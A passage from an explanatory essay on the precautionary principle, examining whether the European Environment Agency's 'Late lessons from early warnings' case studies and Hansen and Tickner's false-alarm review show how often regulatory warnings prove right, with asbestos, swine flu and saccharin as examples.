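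These histories are famous because the warnings were right. The European Environment Agency collected many such cases in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 volume drew twelve lessons from 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The 2013 volume added more cases, including leaded gasoline. Both volumes support the *precautionary principle*, which holds that governments may act against a serious danger before they have full proof.

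A collection that includes only warnings that came true can't show what share of all warnings do. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion whether or not a substance is harmful, and prevents $20 billion of harm if it is. Restricting every suspected substance is worthwhile if more than one warning in 20 is right. If 14 true warnings came with 100 false ones, acting on all of them would cost $114 billion and prevent $280 billion of harm. With 1,000 false ones, it would cost $1,014 billion and prevent the same $280 billion.

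The agency's second volume addresses this objection. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) build on a 2007 review they wrote with a colleague, for which they searched the literature and asked experts for cases in which a government had supposedly regulated a minor or nonexistent danger. They accepted only four of the 88 cases they found as false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, or no government had regulated the risk.

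One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine gave roughly one recipient in 100,000 a paralysing illness. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people.

The list contains only cases that somebody had already called a false alarm, so four out of 88 does not measure how often the warnings that governments acted on were false. The classification also favours precaution, because it does not count unsettled cases as false alarms. Once a government bans a substance, people stop using it and scientists have less reason and less opportunity to study it, so a mistaken ban may remain an unsettled case forever.

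Critics of the precautionary principle also object to how the review classifies cases in which regulating one risk created another. The review puts these in a separate category and doesn't count them as false alarms, but the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Jonathan Wiener regard such side effects as a central drawback of precaution. If banning a pesticide leads to more malaria, for example, the ban may do more harm than good even though the pesticide was dangerous.

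Wiener and his colleagues also object to judging precaution by hand-picked cases. In a 2005 study, they drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 2,900 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated them. A similar sample of early warnings, followed for several decades, could show how many came true, which the 2005 study didn't measure.

The objection is strongest for the earliest warnings. In 1898 a minister could reasonably have doubted one inspector's remarks about dust, and Henderson's 1925 warning was a prediction. The objection is much weaker for later evidence. By 1930 a government study had found lung damage in a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, yet Britain went on using asbestos for another 69 years.
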